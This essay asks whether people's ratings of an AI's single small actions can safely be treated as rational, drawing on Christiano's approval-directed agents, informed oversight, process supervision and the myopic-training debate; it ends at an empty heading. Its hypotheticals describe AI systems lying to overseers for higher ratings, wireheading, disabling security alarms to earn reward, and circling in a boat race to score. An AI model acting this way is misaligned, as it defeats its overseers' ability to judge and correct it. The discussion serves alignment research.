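# Is it safe to assume that people rate an AI's small actions rationally?

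## What the proposal is and what it assumes

Reward learning methods let an AI system use people's behaviour or ratings to infer what they want, so that nobody has to write the goal down by hand. People make mistakes, so the system needs a way to tell which choices reflect what they want and which were errors. One proposal is to ask people to judge only small single actions of the AI. The reasoning is that people seldom make mistakes about small things, so the system can treat those judgements as rational. Whether this is safe depends on two easily confused questions: whether people reason better about small actions, and whether they know what a small action will lead to when the AI understands that better than they do.

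The proposal resembles some recent methods, such as one that David Lindner of Google DeepMind described to Filan (2025) on the podcast AXRP, which scores each action by a person's sense of whether it is generally good. But the problem the proposal addresses is older, and comes from attempts to infer goals from behaviour.

### Learning a goal from behaviour

A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world or each action to represent how much someone wants it. A policy specifies what an agent does in each situation. Ordinary planning starts with a reward function and finds the policy that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with someone's behaviour or feedback and looks for the reward function that would explain it. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on how IRL goes wrong, use the example of a car. The states are the car's possible positions and orientations,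 and the actions are signals to the steering wheel and the brake. The learning system watches an expert driver and looks for the reward function that would explain the driving.

Besides giving demonstrations, a person can rate what the AI did as good or bad, or compare two attempts and pick the better one. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022) argues that all of these methods need a model of how people give feedback, and that they perform much worse when that model is wrong.

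The simplest model is that people always do what is best for their goals. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained the problem with this model to Perry (2018) in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*. If a graduate student procrastinates, plans badly, works frantically as a paper deadline approaches and misses it anyway, a system that assumes optimal behaviour would infer something like "grad students like to miss deadlines". A system that accounted for procrastination could treat the episode as a mistake and help the student meet the next deadline. Shah added that if the system assumes human behaviour is optimal, the behaviour that best satisfies the inferred reward function is what the human was already doing, so the AI can never improve on it.

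### The Boltzmann assumption

So researchers allow for error. Their usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options more often but not always, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes it as the standard model of human decision-making. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common way of training chatbots on people's preferences between answers.) In symbols:

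P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

P(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in situation s. Q(s, a) is the value of that action, including its later consequences. The parameter β, often called the rationality parameter, sets how consistently the person picks the better option.

Suppose someone is choosing between tea, worth 2 to them, and coffee, worth 1. At β = 0.5 the formula gives tea a weight of exp(1), about 2.72, and coffee a weight of exp(0.5), about 1.65. Dividing tea's weight by the total gives a 62% chance that the person picks tea. At β = 5 the chance is 99.3%. At β = 0 it is 50% whatever the drinks are worth to them, so an observer could learn nothing about their preferences from their choices.

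There is a decent case for the Boltzmann formula. In an earlier conversation with Filan, Shah said that a model of human choice has to give every action a reasonable probability and rank better actions above worse ones. The formula does both with few other assumptions, but it cannot describe a person who goes wrong in the same direction each time.

### Slips, biases and false beliefs

Bad feedback has at least three sources, and the rest of the argument depends on keeping them apart.

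Random slips, such as pressing the wrong button, have no pattern, so they average out over many choices. β describes how frequent they are.

Systematic biases push choices the same way every time. *Human irrationality* (2021) illustrates one such bias, short-sightedness, on a small grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. A person who plans no more than four steps ahead sees only the bottom reward and heads for it. A learning system that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the bottom reward cannot be worth much less than the top one, although the person never compared the two. Another systematic bias is the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long a task will take. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a version of the deadline example in which the student starts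 a month ahead, expects the paper to take two weeks, and is still late. A learning system that assumes random noise cannot determine whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

Steinhardt and Evans simulated a similar case, in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it to the last day. After she has put it off for six days, an IRL model that allows only for random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally does it, the model attributes the whole sequence to a great deal of noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns roughly to where it started. A model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting (the tendency to overweight the near future) never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

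The third source is false or missing beliefs. Someone walks to a café that has already closed. If Steinhardt and Evans's learning system assumes that the walker knew the opening hours, it infers that they like walks, not that they wanted a drink. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences.

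The line between bias and false belief is not always clear. Filan suggested to Shah that many textbook biases are really false beliefs about the world, and the planning fallacy is clearly a false, though predictable, belief about how long things take. But biases and false beliefs call for different remedies. Telling the walker the café's opening hours corrects the mistake, while telling procrastinators about procrastination often doesn't help them. Splitting a decision into small steps might well help someone who can only plan a few steps ahead, but it doesn't give them a fact they lack.

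The formula accounts for random slips but not for systematic bias. In the tea and coffee example, if tea really is better for this person but some bias makes them pick coffee nine times in ten, the learning system calculates the difference in value from the nine-to-one odds, as ln(9) divided by β. Coffee then comes out better by 4.4 at β = 0.5 and by 0.44 at β = 5. Changing β changes the size of the inferred preference, but no positive β puts tea ahead. Shah described this result to Filan by saying that the system has to invent some reason why the person wanted the bad action.

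This limits what better tuning can achieve. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes letting β vary, with a lower value wherever cognitive bias is likely, so that suspect judgements count for less. That is sensible, but it requires knowing where the bias is. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) fitted β to simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness. The fitting was useful, but it could not always capture systematically wrong behaviour.

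More data can't settle the matter by itself either, since there is a proof that behaviour alone is compatible with any reward function. Christiano complained in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that splitting human decisions into a good part and a bad part gives no guidance on where to divide them. The attraction of small actions is that nobody would have to decide this if people hardly err when rating them, because there would be hardly any bad part to remove.

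### The argument, step by step

The person who judges the AI's actions is the overseer. An atomic action, or step, is the smallest unit of the AI's behaviour that the overseer has to judge. With those terms the proposal comes to this:

1. People err mostly on long, complex choices. On simple ones they come close to choosing what is best.
2. Judging an atomic action is a simple choice.
3. So a learning system can treat ratings of atomic actions as rational, give or take some random noise.
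4. So an AI trained on those ratings is safe.

Premise 1 has some plausibility. Shah suggested to Perry that people tend to be close to optimal when the consequences of a choice are obvious to them, and that they are less likely to choose best as a task demands more computation. He offered this as an assumption that might make IRL workable, not as a finding, and he left open how to tell when consequences are obvious. Studies of how people actually rate and choose are stronger evidence here than simulations. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* notes that B-Pref, a benchmark built to imitate irrational feedback, drew on neither human data nor the literature on cognitive bias.

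Premise 2 is where I think most of the weight rests.

Shah's version of premise 1 concerns choices with obvious consequences, but an atomic action is only a short one, and many short actions have consequences that are obvious only to an expert. This report uses *knowledge gap* to mean the AI's better understanding, compared with the overseer's, of what an action will cause. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), an essay on agents that take whichever action their overseer would approve of, gives an invented example in which an AI working on futuristic nanotechnology considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The plan fits in one line, but the overseer has no idea what the words mean, and no amount of careful reasoning will help. Studies of people also bear on premise 2, as do proofs about overseers who see or understand less than the AI.

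Premises 1 and 2 are not enough to establish step 3. Even if errors on small actions are rare, those that remain must also be random. Averaging many ratings cancels out random errors, but if raters share a bias, more ratings only make a learning system more confident in it. The relevant evidence includes proofs and simulations of what happens when the assumed model of human choice is wrong, and experiments that train AI systems on ratings of single steps.

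Step 4 also assumes that actions which are each acceptable add up to an acceptable whole. Ten small bank transfers can each look harmless and together empty an account. Training experiments in which approved actions lead to a bad outcome test this assumption directly. A deployed system relies on all four steps at once, so a failure there counts against the argument but does not by itself show which step failed.

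### What "this action is good" can mean

An overseer who calls an action good might mean any of three things, and the mathematics gives each its own quantity. The action may be good in itself, which is its reward, r(s, a). It may be good for what follows, which is the Q in the Boltzmann formula. Shah and colleagues define Q in the usual way:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (expected value of the best continuation)

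where γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count. Or the action may be better than expected, which is its advantage: how much better it is than what the agent would otherwise do in the same state.

Suppose a student spends a dull evening revising alone for an exam, so r = −1. The evening leads to a pass worth 10, and with γ = 0.9 that gives Q = −1 + 9 = 8. The student would otherwise have revised with a friend, which is half as dull and leads to the same pass, so its Q is 8.5. The advantage of revising alone is therefore 8 − 8.5 = −0.5. An honest overseer could rate the evening −1, 8 or −0.5, and a learning system that takes one of these for another goes wrong even though nobody made a mistake.

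Shah and colleagues describe what such a confusion can lead an AI to do. If a system attributes the student's late nights to overvaluing short-term rewards, it may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake, when the student only wanted a finished paper. An AI acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

The three meanings also ask different things of the overseer. Rating an action as good in itself requires no forecast, and premise 2 looks strongest on this reading. But the AI must then work out which sequences of actions collect the most reward, and the overseer has judged none of those sequences. To rate an action as good for what follows, the overseer must forecast everything that follows, however small the action. To rate its advantage, the overseer must also forecast what would follow from whatever the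 AI would have done instead. Approval, in the sense of a judgement made before the results are in that includes how useful the action looks for later, is a rating of the second kind, Q, so the knowledge gap applies to it in full.

### How small is atomic?

The proposal also leaves the size of the unit open. It could be a keystroke, a sentence or a whole task.

A single keystroke gives people almost nothing to judge, because pressing the letter "d" is neither good nor bad until one knows what the agent is typing. Steinhardt and Evans imagine an IRL system that learns from the keys people press on a laptop. If a user keeps forgetting and resetting passwords, the system might infer that resetting them is what the user intends to do. In their second example of how little single steps can reveal about a person's purpose, someone spends 99 days on a boring task for the sake of an important goal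 on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts the behaviour correctly 99% of the time.

A sentence is easier to judge because an overseer can often tell whether it is true or clear, though whether it belongs in an argument depends on the sentences around it. When the action is a whole task, the overseer can see what it was for, but a finished program or a long report is not simple to judge, so premise 2 is no longer supported. RLHF as commonly practised is close to this case, since people compare complete outputs.

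Evaluating smaller actions also means evaluating more of them. The 2026 essay on approval-directed agents points out that a person considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, or millions a year, and estimates that a useful AI workforce would need billions or trillions of evaluations. No staff of overseers could supply that many. A learned imitation of the overseer would have to do most of the judging, and the argument would then also depend on the imitation staying accurate on actions that no person has rated.

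## The case for judging single actions

If a learned imitation of the overseer has to do most of the judging, one might as well design the AI around that imitation from the start. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano did this in the 2010s with his approval-directed agent, and much of the later case for judging single actions builds on that design.

### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano set out the design in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, one of several essays of his on Arbital, a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment. He calls the agent Arthur and its human overseer Hugh. Whenever Arthur has to act, it does three things:

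1. It lists the actions open to it.
2. For each action, it predicts the rating Hugh would give, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he considered that action at length.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Under this procedure, an action's later consequences count only so far as Hugh would consider them when rating it. Arthur gets no credit if an action turns out brilliantly for reasons Hugh could not have foreseen. In Christiano's chess example, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, unlike a goal-directed program, which plays the moves that win.

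That sounds like a poor chess program, and Christiano accepts that the weaker of the two players limits the quality of each decision. Hugh might still want Arthur because Hugh rarely has to rate anything. Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs, and Arthur can take a second to make a choice based on the rating Hugh would give after hours of thought. Hugh can also judge much smaller choices than a chess move, such as which line of play to examine next. Christiano thought that if Arthur made billions of these small decisions, each as Hugh would make it after careful thought, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh. This assumes that good steps add up to a good whole, which is step 4 of the argument for trusting small ratings.

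In the version closest to current machine learning, Hugh rates some of Arthur's past actions, Arthur fits a model to the ratings, and the model makes the predictions. Christiano called this promising but would not have used it where the stakes were high.

Arthur only has to predict how Hugh will rate an action, mistakes included, whereas an IRL system has to separate a person's mistakes from their preferences. Anyone can check Arthur's prediction by asking Hugh, so a misspecified human model shows up as a wrong prediction, which is a much more ordinary problem in machine learning.

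The drawback is that Arthur acts on whatever errors remain in Hugh's ratings. Christiano's defence against these errors is to give Hugh time to think. His position is more cautious than premise 1, which says that people choose close to the best on simple choices, because he doesn't claim that people judge small things reliably at a glance. With hours to think, Hugh should catch most slips and some biases, but he will still lack any facts he has no way of finding out.

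### What the overseer has to know

In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano compares what someone must know to rate an action with what they must know to rate a whole future. A future may span billions of years and contain societies as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. To evaluate it, a person might have to learn more than humanity yet knows and settle every open question about what we value. To evaluate an action well enough to guide an AI, Hugh, the overseer, has to know everything the AI knows, "and nothing more".

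He illustrates this with an AI that must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Suppose the diamond is in box B, but the AI's evidence makes box A 70% likely. An AI that simply wanted the diamond would open A. An overseer with the same evidence and at least as much time to think would also rate A higher, without having to find out where the diamond is. An AI that predicts the overseer's rating therefore opens A too. It misses the diamond, but no other way of choosing would have been better given that evidence.

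Suppose the AI also has a scan that raises the probability that the diamond is in box B to 90%. The overseer can't read scans, so they still prefer A. The AI correctly predicts this, opens A, and probably leaves the diamond behind. This happens even though the action is small and the overseer made no error of reasoning.

Christiano thought such cases fairly harmless, because an Arthur that is cleverer than Hugh expects merely can't use all its cleverness. That is true in the diamond example, but if the scan had shown a bomb in box A, the same procedure would have opened A. Christiano prefers to ask what Hugh would say if he understood the situation, which would include knowing about the bomb. An AI that learns from actual ratings instead learns from what Hugh says without that knowledge.

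A rater who knows more than the AI can also cause trouble, as Christiano's bridge example shows. Arthur, the AI, thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and it believes that Hugh, the rater, knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for staying off, so it drives across. Hugh's ratings would be correct every time, but Arthur would still take a 1% risk of disaster at every such bridge.

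One remedy is for Hugh to rate the action by what Arthur knew, so that driving across scores well only if Arthur had good reason to think the bridge was safe. Another is to make the ratings reflect how bad each outcome would be. Suppose Hugh gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0.995 to a detour and 0 to a crossing that ends in the river. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99, which is lower than the detour's, so Arthur takes the detour. Christiano recommends both remedies. Both require Hugh to do more than identify the right action, and he can rate better if he understands what Arthur was thinking.

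Christiano hoped that AI assistants could give overseers the knowledge they need. He left open whether people can learn enough about a decision in, say, a week of working with such assistants. The problem of giving the overseer access to what the AI knows has since become known as informed oversight.

### Why mistakes might do less damage

An overseer who sometimes makes rating mistakes may still be safer than a badly written goal, partly because approval doesn't require a complete account of human values. Someone who writes a goal for a powerful AI to pursue indefinitely has to decide how the AI should treat tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, infinite quantities, and disputed questions about what it means to decide rationally. Christiano argues in his Arbital essay that an approval-directed agent can work with provisional answers. If those answers support a repugnant action, the overseer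 will give it a low rating, and the agent won't take it.

The overseer can also correct errors as they appear. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano expects that if Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur, the AI, will be lackadaisical and Hugh will notice. Arthur has no reason to hide the problem unless Hugh approves of hiding things, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason, since correction would stop it from pursuing that goal. Likewise, an AI ordered to switch off would do so if the overseer would rate that higher than staying on, even if the AI believed it could do more good by staying on.

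This is a good argument about errors that can be corrected later. Hugh can tell a lazy Arthur to try harder tomorrow, but he can't take back the bridge, and he won't correct a mistake he doesn't recognise.

In his Arbital essay on act-based agents, Christiano argues that an AI needs only a vague understanding of people to rule out the worst irreversible acts. For example, it needs to know very little to guess that its user would not approve of being killed. He pictures the correct understanding of human preferences as surrounded by a wide "crater" of understandings that are good enough. An AI with any of these will ask the user what to do and refrain from manipulating them, and its understanding can then improve.

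Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of optimism about AI alignment, objected that a system predicting people might learn the rule that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility. If its version of utility differed from theirs, it could conclude that they would approve of something that kills them. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction, and that the only question is how hard it would be for a machine to notice the mistake.

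Christiano seems right about that, since a few examples would expose a predictor that predicts people will endorse their own deaths. Ryan Carey raised a harder objection in a comment on the same essay. He agreed that actions near the good ones may also be good if the AI samples from the kinds of things people do, but Arthur looks for the action with the highest predicted rating. Suppose the predictor badly overrates one action in a million. An agent that picks a typical human action will almost never encounter one, but an agent that searches ten million actions can expect to find about ten, and it will favour them because their predicted ratings are so high. The vague-grasp argument therefore works for acts that the predictor rates as terrible, but it is weaker for terrible acts that the predictor rates as excellent.

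### Narrow and ambitious value learning

Christiano grouped approval-directed agents with imitation learners and narrow value learners, and called all three *act-based agents*. An imitation learner does what the user would tell it to do. A narrow value learner does what the user would prefer it to do, given the user's current goals. All three work from short-term preferences about the task at hand, so none needs a theory of what the user ultimately wants.

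In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano gives examples of both. A narrow learner works out that someone wants a Tuesday appointment that inconveniences no one, or wants to fix a bug without introducing new ones. An ambitious learner works out what someone wants over the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing it after they die. If humanity disappeared tomorrow, an ambitious learner could rebuild the kind of civilisation we would have wanted. In the meantime, it might pursue subgoals that look nothing like its user's because it has concluded that they serve the user's real aims better.

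An ambitious learner has to deal with far more human irrationality than a narrow one. It has to extrapolate to questions on which people are uncertain or contradict themselves, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. Rohin Shah adds in *What is narrow value learning?* that people haven't yet developed criteria for judging situations that nobody has seen, which is one reason ambitious learning has to model people as making mistakes. A narrow learner stays within a domain. It may correct errors, but only those that the user would recognise as errors. In the password example, a user would readily confirm that they hadn't meant to forget.

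The boundary between narrow and broad preferences is less clear than in those examples. Christiano considers a machine choosing a chess move. He might want it to castle, to avoid losing the bishop, to win the game, to make people respect his research team, or to help him live a fulfilling life. Each preference is broader than the one before. He could also go narrower and judge the individual steps of thought that produce the move. He admits that he doesn't know where in this range errors become dangerous.

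Narrow learning may not be enough, because a clever machine could make much better long-term plans than any person, and people will want to use them. Christiano answers that achieving some short-term goals would help people a great deal. People want to stay in control of the AI systems they deploy, acquire resources and understand the world better, and an AI could use all its ingenuity to pursue these goals while leaving the larger questions to its users. It could also help them deliberate about those questions with fewer errors. But the AI has to understand correctly what being "in control" means, and apply that understanding in plans its users can't fully follow.

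According to Christiano, all act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users, and this drawback matters most here. He concludes that users must be roughly as capable intellectually as their AI systems, although a user may take days over a decision that the AI makes in seconds, and may delegate the judging to people they trust. If nobody can understand how an action helps, the AI doesn't take it. This keeps the AI safe by leaving its best ideas unused, which puts anyone with less careful competitors at a disadvantage.

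### Supervising process instead of outcomes

Ought (2022), the research organisation that built the AI research assistant Elicit, made a similar case for practical machine learning in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Process supervision here means training on judgements of each step, while outcome supervision means training on the final result alone. For example, an AI business adviser trained on returns learns to favour decisions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser instead learns to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor who has AI tools for examining them. Lindner's method, MONA, later applied a related idea to reinforcement learning.

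Ought argues, in part, that the results of many important tasks come too late to learn from. Nobody can train a model to forecast a vaccine's effects over thirty years by waiting thirty years for each answer. People already trust work of this kind because they understand how someone did it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, even though nobody had launched hundreds of similar telescopes to see how many failed.

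The other part of the case is that AI systems judged by results can game the measure. Any measure of results captures what people want only approximately, and as AI systems become more capable, it may become easier for them to raise the measure by corrupting sensors or institutions than by doing the job. A component has no incentive to do this if people understand its role and judge it by how well it performs that role.

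Ought's example of a good process also answers the worry that a single keystroke is too small to judge. Someone who wonders whether to take iron supplements might clarify the question, search for papers, and check whether each one is a randomised trial and whether it studied people like them. They then discard the papers that fail and summarise the rest. Each step is meaningful on its own, and a supervisor can check most of them in minutes. Premise 2, the claim that judging one step is a simple choice, is most convincing in cases like this. But somebody has to find such steps first, and Ought describes breaking long tasks into short, independently meaningful ones as the fundamental problem.

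One reader commented that complex processes may be harder to check than outcomes. If engineers optimise a system for a known result in a known environment, the reader could probably predict its behaviour and failures better than those of an equally capable program of thousands of hand-written lines. Searching automatically for inputs that make the optimised system fail is probably easier too. People might therefore do better to spend their limited time specifying the outcome. This argument is persuasive where results arrive quickly and are hard to fake, but it doesn't help with the vaccine forecast, where there is no result to specify against. Still, step-by-step checking has a weakness, since a supervisor may understand every line of a long program and miss how two of them interact.

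Ought itself worried about competition, because training a whole system on one measure of success nearly always improves that measure, even as the parts lose their separate meanings. Research on vision and language had already moved toward this kind of training. Ought hoped that process-based systems would resist it by rejecting changes that blurred the roles of their components. Another commenter doubted that the people maintaining such systems would build in that restriction when under pressure to get results.

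### Plans to deceive the overseer

Approval has another advantage, which concerns the AI's incentives more than the overseer's reasoning. Abram Demski explained it in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) by comparing three kinds of agent. Suppose an AI could either report honestly on a project that is going badly or tell Hugh a lie that would delight him. Hugh would give a rating of 0.6 after the honest report and 0.95 after the lie.

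A standard reinforcement learning agent predicts the reward it will receive and acts to get more of it, so it lies. It would also tamper with the device that delivers the reward if it could, a failure known as wireheading.

Demski's next kind, the observation-utility agent, judges possible futures by its current goals. It won't rewrite those goals to make them easier to satisfy, because by its current goals that future is no better. This solves what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem, manipulation of the person, remains. Somebody has to define the goal, and if the definition depends on how much Hugh likes the result, the agent can still do best by lying to him.

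An approval-directed agent chooses actions by how Hugh would rate them now. He might rate a plan to deceive him 0.05, and the agent would go by that rating even though the deception would later leave him delighted. The agent therefore chooses honesty, and no one has to list the forms of deception in advance.

For this to work, Hugh has to recognise the lie when he sees the plan. Christiano also noted that an AI trained on real ratings might come to propose actions whose mere description distorts the reader's judgement. Demski raised the further problems of whether anyone can trust the AI's learned model of the overseer and how an agent that seeks approval for single actions can compete with agents that plan ahead.

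### Pride as a working example

Steven Byrnes took up Demski's comparison in his 2026 essay on approval-directed agents. He accepts the goal but rejects Christiano's way of reaching it, iterated distillation and amplification, in which people use AI assistance to train a somewhat stronger AI and then repeat the process. Byrnes doesn't think such methods would ever produce a very powerful system. He turns instead to people who take pride in their own character, as an example of capable minds that already work in the approval-directed way.

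Alex is proud of being honest. Byrnes explains this by saying that Alex admires someone, again called Hugh, who values honesty, and that the human brain has an innate drive, which he calls Approval Reward, that makes it pleasant to think of oneself as someone Hugh would admire. Alex would love Hugh's approval, and he might be able to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. But as soon as Alex considers this plan, he imagines what Hugh would think of it, and the plan becomes unappealing even if it would work perfectly. The imagined Hugh judges the plan while Alex is still considering it, as the present Hugh does in Demski's third agent.

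The mechanism in the brain is a hypothesis, and Byrnes concedes that Alex might go ahead with the trick anyway. Still, some people keep to their standards when they are sure nobody will find out, so intelligence and this kind of restraint can coexist.

The example also suggests that approval needn't depend on expertise. In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes pointed out that a physicist might take pride in living up to a religious figure or a cartoon character, neither of whom could assess string theory. The physicist imagines them judging the honesty of the work, which takes no knowledge of physics. An overseer might likewise be able to judge an AI's motives without understanding its plans. Good motives would stop the AI from knowingly exploiting the overseer's ignorance, but they wouldn't prevent harm that it failed to foresee. A commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval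 if it drifted away from what is good, since a cartoon character can't object. Byrnes said he had no plan for building such an AI, and he left open both problems that Demski had named.

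## The case against: the overseer may not know what an action will do

An AI with good motives would warn its overseer about a danger he had missed, but an AI that only learns from his ratings has no motive to do so. It can also draw a disastrous conclusion from a choice in which the overseer's reasoning was sound.

Suppose Hugh, the overseer, has to choose between two commands for cleaning up a shop's database. He thinks that the fast one, X, is worth 10 and that the slow one, Y, is worth 8, so he picks X. The AI knows that X has a 20% chance of deleting the customer records, an outcome that Hugh would value at −50. So X is really worth

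0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2

and Hugh should have picked Y. Given what he believed, though, he chose correctly.

Now suppose the AI is still trying to learn how Hugh feels about losing the records, and call that value u. If it assumes that he is rational and knows what it knows, then X must have been worth at least as much to him as Y:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2u ≥ 8

This gives u ≥ 0, so the AI concludes that Hugh doesn't mind losing the records.

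Allowing for random error doesn't help for long. A single choice of X could be a slip, but if Hugh faces the same choice many times, he will pick X as often as someone for whom X is worth 10. An AI that makes the Boltzmann assumption, and already knows β and the value of a successful clean-up, then solves 0.8 × 10 + 0.2u = 10 and gets u = 10. With more data, it becomes more confident that Hugh likes losing his records as much as he likes a successful clean-up. A numerical rating leads to the same answer at once, because Hugh rates X at 10.

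The harm depends on what the AI does with the ratings. An approval-directed agent runs X and takes the 20% risk. An AI that learns a reward function also uses the false value of u in other decisions. If a third command, Z, is certain to delete the records, this AI will prefer Z to Y, even though Hugh never rated Z and would be horrified by it.

The obvious remedy is to tell Hugh about the risk. He would then choose Y, and the same calculation would give u ≤ 0. An AI that kept track of Hugh's beliefs would also see that his choice of X was no evidence of how he felt about deletion. The problem is harder when the AI knows a great deal, much of it difficult to put into words, and nobody can say exactly what the overseer believes.

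### Why smaller actions can make this worse

Hugh doesn't learn about the records when the clean-up is divided into smaller steps, and he may miss things he would otherwise have noticed. He can recognise the purpose of a clean-up, but a motor command that turns a robot's elbow by two degrees has hardly any merit apart from what follows it, and the same is true of most single lines of code. In the equation for Q, the reward for such an action is close to zero, and nearly all the value comes from what follows. An overseer who calls the elbow movement good is forecasting the rest of the motion, even if he doesn't realise it.

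The differences Hugh has to detect also shrink. If a project is worth 100 and a thousand steps contribute equally to it, a good step adds 0.1. If his forecast of where a step leads is off by just 1, the error is ten times the difference between a good step and a useless one. He might do better comparing two finished projects.

Steps that are harmless alone can also be harmful together. Suppose one line of code opens a network port for a test, and a week later another line creates an account with a default password for the same test. A reviewer who sees either line alone has good reason to approve it, but together they let anyone on the internet log in. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer on supervising AI agents, argues that users can intervene meaningfully only if they have enough knowledge, visibility and control to act before small divergences become serious failures,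 and that otherwise their main function is to take the blame.

Some small actions are still easy to judge. For example, Hugh can reject a lie to a customer without predicting its effects, because the lie is bad whatever they are.

### Informed oversight

Arbital's *Informed oversight* states Christiano's problem more formally. An overseer, B, gives each output y of a weaker agent, A, a reward B(y), but B cares about the output's real value, U(y). If B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, then A does what B wants by seeking the highest reward. "Efficient" here means roughly that A can't tell where B's estimates are too high or too low. In the database example, the AI knows that Hugh's rating of X is 12 points too high, so his estimate isn't efficient and the highest reward goes to the wrong command.

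The problem can arise even when the overseer is more intelligent than the AI. In Christiano's early example of plagiarism, an AI is asked for an original picture and copies an obscure painting. The AI may know which painting it copied, while a much smarter overseer who has never seen the painting does not. In a later example, an overseer asks an AI to protect a computer and rewards it whenever no attack seems to have happened. The AI can earn that reward by preventing attacks or by disabling the alarms. The overseer could watch every bit the AI sends across the network and still learn almost nothing, because he doesn't know what the bits do.

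In a discussion of the problem, someone asked Christiano why this was worse than an overseer making the decisions himself, since people's plans have unforeseen consequences too. Christiano answered that people who devise a sophisticated plan normally understand why it works. An AI that searches for highly rated actions can find one that works for reasons the overseer never considered, or one that only appears to work. It may also have picked up patterns from its training data that no one has identified, so Hugh might not learn the same things from the same data.

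### The dispute over myopic training

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that *myopic training*, in which an AI learns to maximise the feedback on its next action alone, has a major drawback and no clear safety benefit. This method can produce a useful AI only if the feedback already includes an estimate of the action's later effects.

Ngo thought this a severe handicap. The designers of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could reward it using a simple rule for who had won. He estimated that the work would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the merits of each move first. The same difficulty arises when an AI sends an email. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a supervisor who can't tell whether the email was a good idea can give a reward of zero and wait for the reply. If the reply is good, the supervisor rewards the AI then, and the learning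 algorithm assigns some of the credit to the email. In myopic training, the supervisor has to rate the email before the reply arrives.

He also argued that judging one action at a time doesn't rule out long-term planning. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s. Then define a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Adding the discounted value of the best continuation to this reward gives M(s, a) back, which is how Q was defined. For example, if Hugh approves of an action at 8, the best next action would get 9, and γ is 0.9, then R is 8 − 8.1 = −0.1. An AI that plans far ahead to collect R therefore prefers exactly the same actions as one that always takes the action with the highest approval.

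Alex Turner, another safety researcher, replied that the equivalence shows very little about danger. Any behaviour, even choosing at random, is optimal under some reward function, and most behaviour doesn't involve seeking power. Turner is right that the formula can't show whether an AI is dangerous, since that depends on what Hugh approves of. But this doesn't refute Ngo's narrower point that if Hugh approves of actions according to their long-term effects, an AI may need to think about those effects to predict his approval.

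Ngo's argument about manipulation is less convincing. He imagined an AI that writes bestselling novels one paragraph at a time and plans to fill a book with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book, and a sufficiently detailed prediction would expose him to the propaganda. Ngo argued that a prediction too rough to expose him would also be too rough for supervising a task like building a rocket, where he must know months in advance which nuts and bolts will be needed. But publishers buy novels after reading a few chapters and an outline, without having to imagine every later page.

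Rohin Shah accepted that approving actions is harder than rewarding outcomes, and that myopic training needn't produce an AI that thinks only one step ahead. But somebody has to predict an action's long-term effects, because nobody can wait a hundred years to rate it, and Shah didn't trust the AI to choose by the overseer's idea of what is good. His main defence was that small errors in a reward function can make a catastrophe the best-scoring outcome, whereas small errors in approval are unlikely to. His example was an AI in a boat-racing game that went round in circles because this scored well. A person judging each move wouldn't have approved.

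Ngo argued that if the supervisor approved of whatever he expected to yield more berries, the AI would learn to acquire power, since power helps with collecting berries. Shah answered that the supervisor would disapprove when he saw the AI trying to take over the world. Ngo replied that a supervisor who noticed this could just as well give the AI a low reward. Turner thought a dangerous plan would still need many roughly independent approvals to fit together. Ngo denied that the approvals were independent, because the supervisor asks the same question about every action.

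Shah and Ngo eventually agreed that their main disagreement was about whether people can approve of an action without estimating how good its consequences are. Shah thought they could, since people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb. He suggested that most people don't work out the results before they reject killing one person to give the organs to five others. He conceded that an overseer training an AI more intelligent than himself would probably have to judge actions by their consequences, but he expected assistance to keep the overseer ahead of the AI.

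His defence works for the boat and for a takeover attempt that the supervisor can see. It doesn't help with X, which looks like any other clean-up command and breaks no rule of thumb. Hugh will approve of X unless somebody tells him about the records.

### Judging what one doesn't understand

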